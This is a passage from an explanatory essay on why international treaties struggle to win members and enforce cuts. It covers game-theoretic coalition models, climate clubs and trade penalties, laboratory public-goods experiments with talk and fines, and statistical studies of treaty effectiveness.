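which means that *k* is at most 3. The third member is exactly indifferent, and every later one would lose. (A coalition of two is also stable, since a third country gains nothing by joining.) The reward for joining grows in step with the size of the group, but the cost grows with its square. Because *b*, *c* and the number of countries all drop out, the limit is three whether cuts are cheap or expensive. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, a review of these models, derives the same limit.

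With ten countries, the payoffs are as follows.

| Members | Total cut | Payoff of each member | Payoff of a member that leaves | Penalty needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 10 | 9.5 (every country) | | |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 52 | 27.5 | 39.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

If each of the ten countries cut 10 units, their joint payoff would rise from 95 to 500, the highest possible total. The stable treaty raises it to 143, achieving about 12% of the possible gain. With a hundred countries, it would achieve about 0.1%. Cheaper bargaining can't improve these figures, because bargaining is already free in the model.

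The bottom row shows why the full treaty fails. A country that leaves cuts 1 unit instead of 10, which saves it 49.5. The other nine respond by cutting 9 units each instead of 10. Together with the leaver's own smaller cut, this reduces its benefit by 18. It is still 31.5 better off, so only a larger penalty would keep it in.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, was among the first to conclude that treaties can do little to improve matters when many countries share a resource. Kolstad (2014), in *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, explains that some treaties in Barrett's simulations attracted many members, but generally only where cooperation added little to what countries would have done anyway.

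A simpler model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997), the working paper behind a 1999 article, shows why. Each country either cuts or does not. Suppose that cutting costs a country 4 and that each country's cut is worth 3 to every country, itself included. Two countries that cut together pay 4 each and receive 6, while one that cut alone would lose 1. If either of the two left, the other would stop cutting, so both stay. A third member has no such reason to stay, because the other two would keep cutting without it. With 150 countries, only two sign, although every country would gain 446 if all cut.

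Now suppose that cutting costs a country 149 and that each cut is worth 1 to every country. A treaty benefits its members only if all 150 countries join, so every country is indispensable. All of them join, and each gains 1.

Real treaties usually have more than three members. The average environmental treaty has 25, according to Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Barrett's result accounts for some of the larger treaties, since a treaty can be large because it achieves little. To be both large and demanding, a treaty needs something that makes staying out less attractive.

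### Leaving and cheating

Countries mostly keep the treaties they sign. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes attributed this to the custom of honouring treaties and concluded that sanctions hardly matter. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because governments avoid agreements that would require much of them.

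Barrett thinks this debate confused compliance with participation. Customary law requires a state to comply with the treaties it has joined, but no rule requires it to join one. To separate the two problems, he assumed that every signatory always complies. If the cost of taking part does not depend on how many others do, this assumption does not change the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation. He concluded that the difficulty of deterring free riders, not of enforcing compliance, limits cooperation.

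He reasons that the worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a punishment large enough to keep members from leaving will also keep them from cheating. It is hard to find a punishment that the other members would actually carry out.

Suppose five countries have a treaty under which each pays 4 for a cut worth 3 to each country. One of them cheats for a year and then has to make amends by cutting alone while the others do nothing. The other four would each receive 3 that year, but if they forgave the cheat and all five made cuts again, each would get 11. They will forgive it, so it has little to fear. With only two countries, the other country would get 3 by punishing the cheat and 2 by forgiving it, so the threat is credible.

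Free communication makes harsher threats less credible because it lets the punishers agree not to punish. If countries are patient enough, a threat to abandon the treaty forever after a single offence can make any number of them comply. In the example with ten countries, it is enough for each to value the next period at least half as much as the present one. But if one country does leave, the other nine get 41.5 each by continuing the treaty without it and 9.5 each by abandoning it, so nine governments that can meet and talk will not carry out the threat.

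Harstad disagrees with Barrett that getting countries to join is harder than getting members to comply. A country that stays out does so openly, so the others scale back their cuts. A member that cheats benefits from the others' full efforts until the others notice. When all ten countries have joined, leaving raises a member's payoff from 50 to 81.5, but secretly cutting 1 unit instead of 10 raises it to 90.5. Even in the stable treaty of three, a member gains nothing by leaving but gains 2 by cheating. Barrett's argument therefore depends on members detecting cheating and responding to it quickly. Harstad shows that better monitoring would allow deeper cuts. Monitoring is a transaction cost only in the wide sense, and making it cheaper does nothing about a country that openly declines to join.

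### Trade restrictions and the climate club

If members can only punish a free rider by polluting more, they also harm themselves. A penalty unrelated to pollution, usually a trade penalty, can avoid this.

Suppose the treaty's members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each broken trading link lowers both countries' payoffs by 4. A country that faces nine members loses 36 by staying out, which reduces its payoff from 81.5 to 45.5. It would get 50 by joining, so it joins. If it faces only five members, it stays out, because it gets 9.5 outside and only 6 inside, where it would have to stop trading with the four remaining outsiders. It is indifferent when six others have joined and prefers to join when seven or more have. Barrett observes that participation then resembles a game in which everyone wants to do what the others do, even though cutting pollution is still a prisoner's dilemma.

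The members may not want to carry out the threat, however, since each of them would lose 4 by cutting off the last outsider. Barrett argues that the threat to restrict trade was credible for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to outsiders. He is doubtful about climate change, because the production of all goods emits greenhouse gases and it is virtually impossible to work out the emissions behind each one.

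In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposes a club whose members each keep a minimum carbon price at home, for instance $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of their carbon content. A small tariff usually benefits the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers absorb part of it by lowering their prices. Members would therefore gain by punishing outsiders.

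Nordhaus simulated the club with a 15-region model of the world. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions were those that cut emissions very little. With a 2% tariff, the United States would lose $10 billion a year if it were the only region outside the club. It would also emit about 800 million tons more, which would do $16 billion of damage to the rest of the world. When he did the same calculation for each region, the penalties added up to $102 billion and the damage to $124 billion, so the tariff comes fairly close to charging each region for the harm it does abroad.

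A relatively low tariff was enough to achieve high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 a ton. In an analysis, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, singles out a 3% tariff with a $25 carbon price as a strong incentive to join. Bourany (2024), who models a club of the same design, finds that it can attract more countries only by lowering the carbon tax.

A duty based on the carbon content of imports, like Europe's carbon border charge, gives countries less reason to join. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, for example, so such a duty would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

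The club's weak point is retaliation. In the simulation, the United States would gain $23 billion a year even as the club's only member, by taxing imports from everyone else. Other countries would be unlikely to accept this. Nordhaus wants to amend international trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation, but countries that expect to be outside the club have little reason to agree. The club therefore requires a separate agreement on trade law first.

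### Minimum participation rules and side payments

A minimum participation rule lowers the payoff of staying out, with no need for an outside penalty. If the treaty binds nobody until all ten countries have joined, a country that refuses gets 9.5 instead of the 81.5 it would get if the other nine cooperated without it, so it prefers to join and get 50. If the threshold is seven, each of the seven signatories is needed and gets 27.5, while the three outsiders get 51.5 each. That is more than the 50 they would get under full cooperation, so every country hopes that others will meet the threshold.

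The rule that all ten countries must join works only if the parties can't change it. If nine have joined and the last refuses, the nine could rewrite the clause and go ahead for 41.5 each, and the tenth would still get its 81.5 by staying out. In Okada's model of repeated meetings, the freedom to reopen a contract helped bring everybody in, but here it undermines the threat that the treaty will fail without full membership. If the clause can't be changed, the tenth country can hold out and demand payment for its signature.

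Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum participation clauses require. He suspects that these clauses usually help countries coordinate and do little to deter free riders.

Side payments can fail to hold a treaty together when countries are alike. Four members get 14 each, or 56 in total, and any of them could get 15.5 by leaving. Keeping all four would take 62, so no division of the 56 is enough.

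In 1993, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed that payments can enlarge a coalition if some members first commit to staying. If three countries commit, bringing in a fourth raises their joint payoff by 7.5, and the newcomer needs only 1.5 to make joining worthwhile. They could keep recruiting until there were seven members, when the payments would use up the whole gain. But nothing stops a sovereign state from breaking a promise never to leave, and Barrett complains that economists who assume such commitments are "shooting the problem dead".

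Payments matter more when countries differ, since a country that gains little from clean air may not join without them. According to Harstad's review, Barrett later found that payments can be necessary for a large coalition when countries are very unequal, while Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider found that payments can also increase emissions.

Payments can also make an agreement less stable. Nordhaus imagines three regions that have 300 to share and decide by majority. They might agree on 100 each, but two could then vote for 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could respond by offering one of the two a better deal, and a majority could overturn any other division in the same way. His club therefore does not share out the gains, although it would excuse poor countries from membership until their incomes rise.

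### Technologies that change the payoffs

Some technologies become cheaper for each country as others adopt them. Suppose that a new technology is worth 10 to each of ten countries, and costs each adopter 21 minus 2 for every other country that has adopted it. With five other adopters it costs 11, which is more than it is worth, but with six it costs 9. A treaty then only has to get seven countries to adopt it together. None of them will want to give it up, and the other three will adopt it without any penalty.

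This is an assurance game, so reliable promises may be all the parties need. But negotiators can't give a technology this property, so they have to find one that already has it and write the treaty around it.

Even without technology of this kind, the limit of three depends on how the cost of cutting rises. Karp and Simon (2012) prove in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that the limit holds if each unit cut brings the same benefit and the cost of one more unit rises at a steady or increasing rate. The limit can fail if that cost instead jumps and then levels off, which may happen when a country uses up its cheap options and turns to another technology.

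Suppose that each of the ten countries can cut one unit cheaply, as before, and nine more at a cost of 7.5 each by replacing its coal plants. Seven treaty members would not replace their plants, because each unit cut is worth only 7 to them together, but eight members would. Each of the eight gets 14 if it stays and only 9.5 if it leaves, since the remaining seven would then keep their coal plants. The eight-member treaty captures 80% of the possible gain.

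Karp and Simon argue that economists have been too quick to tell governments that no large treaty can work without punishment. Their result weakens the case for a universal limit of three members, but it still requires each member to be indispensable, which is true only at particular costs.

### What the others do after a country leaves

In the standard model, a coalition that loses a member carries on with slightly smaller cuts. Harstad's review includes models in which the coalition's response does more harm to the country that left, so larger coalitions become stable.

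One of them concerns how long an agreement lasts. Suppose a treaty can limit emissions but can't control investment in clean technology. A country that has invested heavily can meet a tight limit more easily, so the others will push it to accept one at the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest little when that negotiation is near. Members avoid this problem by signing a long agreement when every country expected to join has done so. If one is missing, they may prefer a short agreement, because they expect it to join next time and don't want to lock in the smaller group. The resulting low investment hurts every country, including the missing one, which makes staying out less attractive.

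How much this helps depends on the cost of investing in clean technology relative to the cost of using less energy. If countries value the next period at 90% of the present one, Harstad's formulas allow four members when the ratio of these costs is 2, nine when it is 1.2, and 21 when it is 1. Harstad assumes that emission limits bind members for as long as the agreement lasts, and that members choose its length after seeing who has joined. He advises against announcing the length earlier. When Thomas Eichner and Gilbert Kollenbach changed the timing so that a short agreement no longer discouraged investment, the coalition was small again.

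Larger coalitions are also stable if countries are farsighted, meaning that each considers who else would leave after it. A coalition of four shrinks to three because one member gains by leaving. If a country leaves a coalition of five, a second member therefore leaves too, and the first to leave gets 15.5 instead of the 17.5 it had as a member, so five is stable. By the same reasoning, six and seven are unstable, and the next stable sizes are 8, 13 and 20. In the world of ten countries, a treaty with eight members would cut 66 units in total and capture about 76% of the possible gain. These results assume that a country that leaves can never return and that every government works out the whole chain of departures.

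Greater concern for others can make a coalition smaller. Kolstad modeled countries that care about fairness and the total payoff as well as their own, and found that stable coalitions shrank, although countries outside them might cut more.

The last approach is to ask less of everyone. Suppose each member, when setting its cuts, gives the other members' gains a weight *w* smaller than 1. A coalition is then stable with up to 1 + 2/w members. With a weight of 2/9, all ten countries join, cut 3 units each and get 25.5 each, the same as any one of them would get by leaving. Members of the stable three-country treaty also cut 3 units each, but the ten-country treaty captures 40% of the possible gain instead of 12% because all ten countries cut that much.

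But it doesn't get deeper as the number of countries grows. By the same formula, the most ambitious treaty that a hundred countries would all join also has each of them cutting 3 units, when the best cut would be 100 each. That treaty captures 4% of the possible gain.

The members must also resist improving the terms. Once all ten have joined, each could get 50 instead of 25.5 if they all agreed to cut 10 units, but then a country would again gain by staying out. Barrett makes a similar point about treaties that governments negotiate by consensus. Every country may join such a treaty, but free riding persists because each does too little.

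## Laboratory experiments with people who may talk first

Dixit and Olson assume that the farms in their valley care only about their own payoffs and can work out what everyone else will do, and Barrett assumes the same of the countries in his treaties. People are often more generous than that, and sometimes more vindictive. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have had volunteers play such games for money. Experimenters can allow or forbid talking while keeping everything else the same.

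### Four players and a common pot

Most of these experiments use some version of the *public goods game*. Each of four players receives 20 points, which the experimenter later exchanges for cash, and secretly decides how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot gives 0.4 points to each player, including those who put nothing in.

If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 points and each ends the round with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end with 24 each and the fourth with 44. The game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma because a point in the pot is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it, so each player does better by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

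Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, ran this game at the University of Amsterdam with ten groups that stayed together for 20 rounds and could not talk. Players gave an average of 12.4 points in the first round, which selfish players would not do, but only 0.7 in the last. When each point in the pot paid 0.65 to every player, contributions fell more slowly, to 7.1 in the last round.

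### Talk, fines and both

Players cooperate much more when they can talk. In 1995, David Sally pooled more than 100 experiments run between 1958 and 1992 and found that talk raised the rate of cooperation by 40 percentage points or more, even in games that people played only once. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis also found a large effect, more than twice as large for face-to-face talk as for written messages. The effect was stronger in larger groups, although even the large groups in these experiments were small enough to fit in one room.

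The talk in these experiments is cheap talk, since nobody has to keep a promise, and a player who cares only about money should ignore it. People evidently dislike breaking promises they have made in person, and talking also lets them settle how much each should give. In 2006, Olivier Bochet, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman reported that groups of four did almost as well in a chat room as face to face. Groups that could exchange only numbers, such as possible contributions, did hardly better than groups that could not communicate.

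*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared talk, fines, and the two together. Eight players shared a resource something like a fishing ground. In each round, each player divided 25 tokens between a safe investment that paid 5 cents a token and the resource, where each extra token lowered the return for everybody. The group gained most if it put a total of 36 tokens into the resource. Selfish players would together put in 64, which would give the group about 40% of the possible gain.

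Groups that could neither talk nor fine one another earned about 21% of the possible gain. One conversation before play raised the figure to about 55%, and a conversation before every round raised it to about 73%. Players who talked only once broke their agreement about a quarter of the time, roughly twice as often as when they could talk before every round.

In other groups, players could not talk but could pay a fee to fine one another. They got 37% of the possible gain from the resource, but only 9% after fees and fines. Groups that talked once and then chose to set up their own system of fines did best, getting about 93%, or 90% after fees and fines. Groups that talked and decided against fines got about 56%. These were only a handful of groups, and the ones that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

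Fines can also work without talk. In 2000, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players in the four-person game with 20 points pay to reduce one another's earnings, and contributions rose close to the maximum in groups that stayed together. But in the shared-resource game, players who had not agreed on how much each could take lost most of the gains by fining one another. Talking first prevented most of that loss.

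### Who agrees to be bound

Players in the shared-resource game could not exempt themselves from the fines, whereas a farm can stay away from the meeting about the flood wall and a state can decline to sign a treaty.

Hong and Lim's *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* tested the Dixit-Olson game, in which players can choose not to take part. The players fell short of full efficiency but did better than the theory predicts, particularly when there were more of them. Letting them talk before they decided whether to take part helped little, which is unsurprising when everyone would rather stay out and let others take part.

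Kosfeld and colleagues studied a version in which players can bind themselves. Each of the four players first says whether they are willing to join an organisation whose members must put all 20 points into the pot. The willing players then vote, and the organisation forms only if all of them approve. Its members share a cost of 2 points, and outsiders can still give nothing. The table shows what each player earns if outsiders do give nothing, and how often the willing players approved the organisation.

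| Players willing to join | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with | How often they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 4 | 31.5 | no outsiders | 69% |

Players who care only about money should form an organisation of three and let the fourth ride free, as in the treaty of three countries, because each member would then get 23.3, compared with 20 without an organisation. But players usually rejected organisations of three. Of the organisations that did form, 83% included all four players, and in the last five rounds, groups in which all four were willing to join approved the organisation 94% of the time. Over the 20 rounds, players gave 10.6 points on average and achieved 51% of the possible gain, compared with 5.0 points and 25% in groups that could not form an organisation.

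Members may vote against an organisation of three because they find it unfair that the outsider finishes almost 21 points ahead of each of them. A member will vote no if each point of that gap bothers him as much as losing a sixth of a point. Voting no can also be a good strategy when the same group plays repeatedly, because a player who sees the others refuse to go ahead without him learns that he gains nothing by staying out. Okada, who helped run the experiment, later built his model of repeated meetings on similar reasoning. These refusals often left groups with no organisation, although three members would each have gained by going ahead.

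Detemple and Kosfeld found in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025) that larger groups formed organisations less often and contributed less. They repeated the experiment with groups of four, eight and twelve, adjusting the payoffs so that an organisation covering a given share of the group, such as three-quarters, was equally profitable at every size. An organisation formed in 39% of rounds with four players, 15% with eight and 11% with twelve. Average contributions were 6.0, 3.2 and 2.4 points out of 10, respectively.

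Players were much the same in all three cases. About one in five always voted against an organisation that left anybody out, though nearly all of these objectors voted yes when everybody had joined. If one participant in five refuses, three participants will all agree about half the time, seven about a fifth of the time, and eleven 9% of the time. All the players were willing to join in 37% of attempts by groups of four, but in only 2% of those by groups of twelve. After the others refused to go ahead without them, 45% of outsiders in groups of four joined in the next round, compared with 28% in the larger groups.

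The bargaining-cost explanation also predicts that agreements will be rarer among many parties. In this experiment, agreement became rarer as groups grew, even though joining and voting took only a few clicks in groups of any size. A link between the number of parties and failure is therefore weak evidence that talking and drafting are too burdensome. However, the players could not talk, change the terms or pay an outsider to join.

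In the theory of modest treaties, asking less of each member can bring more people in. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) tested this in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. They found that few players joined a coalition that required its members to do what was best for the members as a group, and that, contrary to the theory, asking less did not attract more members. It helped to let each member propose a minimum contribution and make the lowest proposal binding on all of them. This works much like a consensus rule, since no member has to accept a higher minimum than he or she proposed. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that people's willingness to accept terms depends on how the group arrives at them.

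### Leaving after seeing what the others did

The freedom to stay out causes most of the trouble in these games, but the freedom to leave can reduce it. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, separated the two in a game that pairs of strangers played once. Each player had 20 tokens. A token was worth 3 points to a player who kept it, or 2 points to each of the two players if it went into the common account. Each player got 80 points if both gave everything and 60 if neither gave anything. If one gave everything and the other gave nothing, the first got 40 and the second got 100.

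In one version, both players had to choose to enter the game, and if either declined, both received 61 points. This entry choice had no effect on contributions. In another version, they played first, saw what the other had given, and could then withdraw, which left both with 61. Contributions rose substantially. Someone who had given everything to a partner who gave nothing could withdraw and get 61 instead of 40, which also cut the partner's payoff from 100 to 61. Players used the option mainly to retaliate, and their partners seem to have expected this.

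The threat works because withdrawing cancels the benefit for both sides. A country that leaves a climate treaty, however, can't take the cleaner air away from those who never contributed to it. The result therefore applies best to agreements that need every party, such as a deal between two firms or a treaty that ends when anyone leaves.

### A disaster at a known or an unknown point

Promises should help players cooperate in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, turned one game into the other by changing a single fact. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, with the first ten costing 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each, and another €20 that they could not spend. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents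 to each of the ten players. If the group contributed too few chips, a "catastrophe" took €15 from each player.

In one version, every player knew that the group needed 150 chips. If nine players contribute 15 each, a tenth who does the same pays €6, brings the group to 150 and leaves with €32.50. A tenth player who contributes nothing saves the €6 but suffers the catastrophe and leaves with €22.75. Each player therefore wants to contribute if the others do.

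In another version, a computerised spinning wheel picked the number of chips needed after everyone had contributed, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. Each extra chip above 100 lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player on top of the usual 5 cents. An expensive chip therefore returned 20 cents to the player who paid €1 for it, but €2 to the group. The group would have done best by contributing all 200 chips, but each player did best by keeping their own expensive ones.

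Both versions allowed the same talk. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, and neither was binding.

| | 150 chips needed | Between 100 and 200 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average target proposed | 152 | 166 |
| Average total pledged by a group | 147 | 158 |
| Average total contributed by a group | 151 | 77 |
| Players who gave less than they had pledged | 2% | 82% |
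| Groups that avoided the catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Players who faced an unknown threshold proposed and pledged more than those who knew it, but gave about half as much. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they had meant their proposals to motivate the others. When the threshold was known, players trusted one another because each could see that the others had good reason to keep their word. Both groups that failed in that version did so because one player gave far less than he or she had pledged, so a single player can make an assurance game among ten people break down. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference. When the loss could be anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided the catastrophe.

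The players could exchange only numbers, a form of communication that had almost no effect in Bochet, Page and Putterman's public goods game. Numbers were enough when people needed only to know what the others intended to do. The experiment can't rule out that a long face-to-face conversation would have helped some of the groups with an unknown threshold succeed.

With these payoffs, an expensive chip repays the player who buys it only if the possible thresholds lie within a range of about 16 chips. Groups should succeed when the range is narrower than this and fail when it is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether cooperation depends on a dividing line of this kind, and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to it. Research that narrows a wide range may therefore have no effect on cooperation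 until the range is much narrower.

### Reviews and trade penalties

Governments can't choose how uncertain a climate threshold is, but they can try to make pledges more effective by reviewing one another's, as they do under the Paris Agreement. Before the 2015 agreement, Barrett and Dannenberg began testing this approach with a game in which the threshold was again uncertain, and players set a common target, made pledges and reviewed one another. They report in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (2016) that reviews affected targets and pledges more than contributions, and that where reviews raised contributions, the effect was relatively small. "What they want is some kind of assurance that others will contribute," Barrett told Inside Climate News for *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

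Pledges did better in a laboratory version of a bargaining model by Harstad, in which the parties make pledges and then review them. The procedure raised efficiency in every setting, including those where the theory predicted no gain, possibly because players who are willing to cooperate if others do could use it to test their partners without risk.

A trade penalty changes the payoffs. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), each player either keeps a contribution worth 5 or gives it up so that every player gets 2. Players also trade with one another and can impose tariffs. Linking trade to contributions creates a club like Nordhaus's, whose members put a tariff on everyone else. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that outsiders would keep a promise not to retaliate. If outsiders can retaliate, the linked game is at best an assurance game.

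The players voted on whether to link trade to the public good. Under one rule, a single vote in favour forced everybody into the linked game. Under the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for the rest, like the minimum participation rule in a treaty. The stricter rule led to fewer attempts, but a larger share of them succeeded and players earned more overall. Its advantage was greatest when trade was worth little compared with the public good. A trade war is costly for everyone, so a failed attempt can leave players worse off than if nobody had tried.

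### What these games leave out

Most of the players were students playing for small sums. Kosfeld's participants earned €23.90 on average for about two hours, and the catastrophe in the Magdeburg experiment cost €15. A person may give up a few euros to keep a promise when a government would not give up billions. But governments also meet again for decades and can employ people to work out what everyone stands to gain, both of which should help them cooperate. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more.

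The experimenters also settled in advance much of what real negotiators argue about. The players in each group had the same payoffs and knew what they were, so nobody could claim to be a special case. The experimenter counted the chips, so monitoring was not a problem. In the main version of Kosfeld's game, members of an organisation could not break their commitment once they had made it. Because talking took almost no time or money, these experiments can show that agreements fail even when neither is lacking, but they can't measure how many real agreements fail for lack of them.

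Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, makes a more basic objection in the Inside Climate News article. She thinks climate policy has stalled mainly because those who would lose from it within each country, above all fossil fuel companies, fight to stop it. If she is right, a government may refuse a treaty that would benefit most of its own citizens, and games that treat each country as one player with a single budget can't explain why.

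The same problem affects promises. A student who pledges 15 chips decides alone, a few minutes later, whether to buy them, but a minister who pledges to cut emissions needs a parliament to pass the law and a successor who won't repeal it. A chief executive who promises to slow down needs the board and the investors to agree.

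## Statistical comparisons of many treaties

Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, most of them between two countries, so researchers can study the results of promises made by ministers as well as by students in experiments. The largest statistical comparison, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), combined the results of decades of research on treaties with more than two members. Treaties on trade and finance were the only exception to this pattern of failure. Among the other treaties, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help.

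### From 24,096 records to 82 studies

The project began as health research, and Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) set out the plan in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*. They sought every quantitative study of how an international law had affected health or the conditions that shape it, which they defined broadly enough to include war, trade, finance, human rights and the environment. Two reviewers would independently screen each title and abstract, and pairs of reviewers would then read the remaining studies.

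The work took ten years. Hoffman writes on the website of Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and kept 224 studies. Only 82 of those reported enough data to combine, and they gave 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties. The team judged only two of the 82 studies to be at serious risk of bias, which is generous because nobody can assign treaties to countries at random.

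The studies measured outcomes ranging from child labour to carbon emissions, so the team needed a common scale. The 2016 plan was to divide the difference in outcome between countries with and without a treaty by the standard deviation among countries. If members emit 9 tons of carbon dioxide per head, non-members emit 10 and the standard deviation is 5, the result is 0.2, which by convention is a small effect.

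Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that the team converted the results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. A treaty that cut emissions by 1% with a standard error of 0.25% would have a Z-statistic of 4. One that cut them by 20% with a standard error of 10% would have a Z-statistic of only 2, although it probably did far more good. The statistic alone shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, but not how many tons of emissions a treaty saved.

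### Trade against everything else

Trade and finance was the only one of the six policy areas with consistent evidence that treaties had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Two of the largest intended effects in studies of social and civil liberties also came from a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which researchers associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

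The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record. Researchers associated it with worse human rights practices, more child labour and no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

The title of the 2022 paper goes further than this evidence supports. If researchers estimate that a treaty cut pollution by 8%, with a confidence interval from −2% to 18%, they can't rule out that it did nothing, but it may well have been worth having. Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties outside trade "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". The sample is also small, with 53 treaties averaging about nine per policy area. Morin and Blouin (2019) analysed 2,280 environmental treaties in *How environmental treaties contribute to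 global health governance*, so even if all 53 had been environmental, they would have made up little more than 2% of that number. An average also hides the successes within a group, such as the Montreal Protocol.

### Penalties on paper

Hoffman and colleagues compared four features of treaty design in the five areas outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures let somebody report a breach, oversight assigns a body to monitor members, and transparency rules require members to disclose what they are doing. Enforcement penalizes a breach, for example with a financial sanction or expulsion from the treaty's governing bodies. Only enforcement showed potential to make treaties more effective. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these areas that lack enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

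That advice rests on few cases, because such treaties rarely contain penalties. *A Critical Evaluation of International Agreements Towards a Revised Categorization*, a 2023 assessment of ten agreements on wildlife areas that cross borders in southern Africa, gave all of them the lowest mark for regional enforcement. A government that neglects its duties under these agreements faces no discernible consequences, and the only real recourse for the others seems to be to withdraw. The few treaties that do include penalties may differ from the rest in other ways.

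Fines and expulsions can't reach a country that never signs, and even members may escape a penalty that the treaty provides for. Many trade agreements now include promises on labour rights and the environment, some legally enforceable and some not. Economists who compared the two kinds found, in work published in 2025, that the enforceable promises had no effect on the outcomes they were supposed to improve. Governments rarely use the enforceable clauses. The United States brought the first labour dispute to reach a panel under a trade agreement, a case against Guatemala that it lost in 2017.

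Political scientists who compared more than 200 global environmental treaties found that countries were less likely to join those with specific obligations, but not those with monitoring and enforcement. Treaties that offered assistance attracted more members, which fits the theory of side payments. The result for enforcement suggests that governments don't expect the penalties they accept to hurt much.

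### Who joins, and who accepts penalties

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that governments choose which treaties to join. Suppose 50 countries were going to cut their emissions by 20% anyway and another 50 were going to cut nothing. A treaty that changes nobody's behaviour might attract most of the first group and a few of the second, so its members would cut more on average than non-members.

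| | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that would cut 20% anyway | 40 | 10 |
| Countries that would cut nothing | 10 | 40 |
| Average cut | 16% | 4% |

Members cut 12 percentage points more than outsiders, although the treaty had no effect. A researcher who knew which countries had planned to cut could compare members and outsiders with the same plans and would find no difference, but governments' intentions are hard to observe. For this reason, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that high compliance proves little.

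Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested whether treaties change what states do or mainly attract states that are already willing to comply. She re-examined an International Monetary Fund rule under which members can formally give up restrictions on payments for trade. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that countries which made this commitment imposed fewer restrictions. Using a statistical model that allowed for unobserved reasons for signing, von Stein concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain them. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them. They criticised her model's assumptions and argued that selection explained little of the difference between the two estimates. The dispute concerned a finance treaty, so the selection problem exists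 even in the area where treaties look most successful.

Governments also choose a treaty's penalties. If a second treaty with fines attracted only countries that were going to cut 20% anyway, its members would outperform those of the first by four points, and the difference would look like an effect of the fines. Skodvin and Hovi suggest that the United States is most likely to support enforcement when it would change other countries' behaviour a lot and its own very little. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* says this is probably part of the truth. The bias can also run the other way, because negotiators may insist on penalties only when they expect cheating, which would make enforcement look less useful than it is.

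Comparing the same countries before and after they join a treaty avoids some of these difficulties but creates others. Almost every country has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so there are hardly any outsiders to compare with. In *Treaties and Human Rights*, Chilton and Posner (2018) argue that the improvements some scholars have found after ratification may reflect long-term trends. If rights were improving everywhere, they would be better after a country ratified than before, even if the treaty had no effect.

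Comparing members with outsiders also assumes that the treaty doesn't affect outsiders' emissions. If a factory that emits a thousand tons moves from a member to a non-member, members' emissions fall by a thousand tons and outsiders' rise by the same amount. The difference between the two groups shifts by two thousand tons, although total emissions haven't changed.

### Why trade may be different

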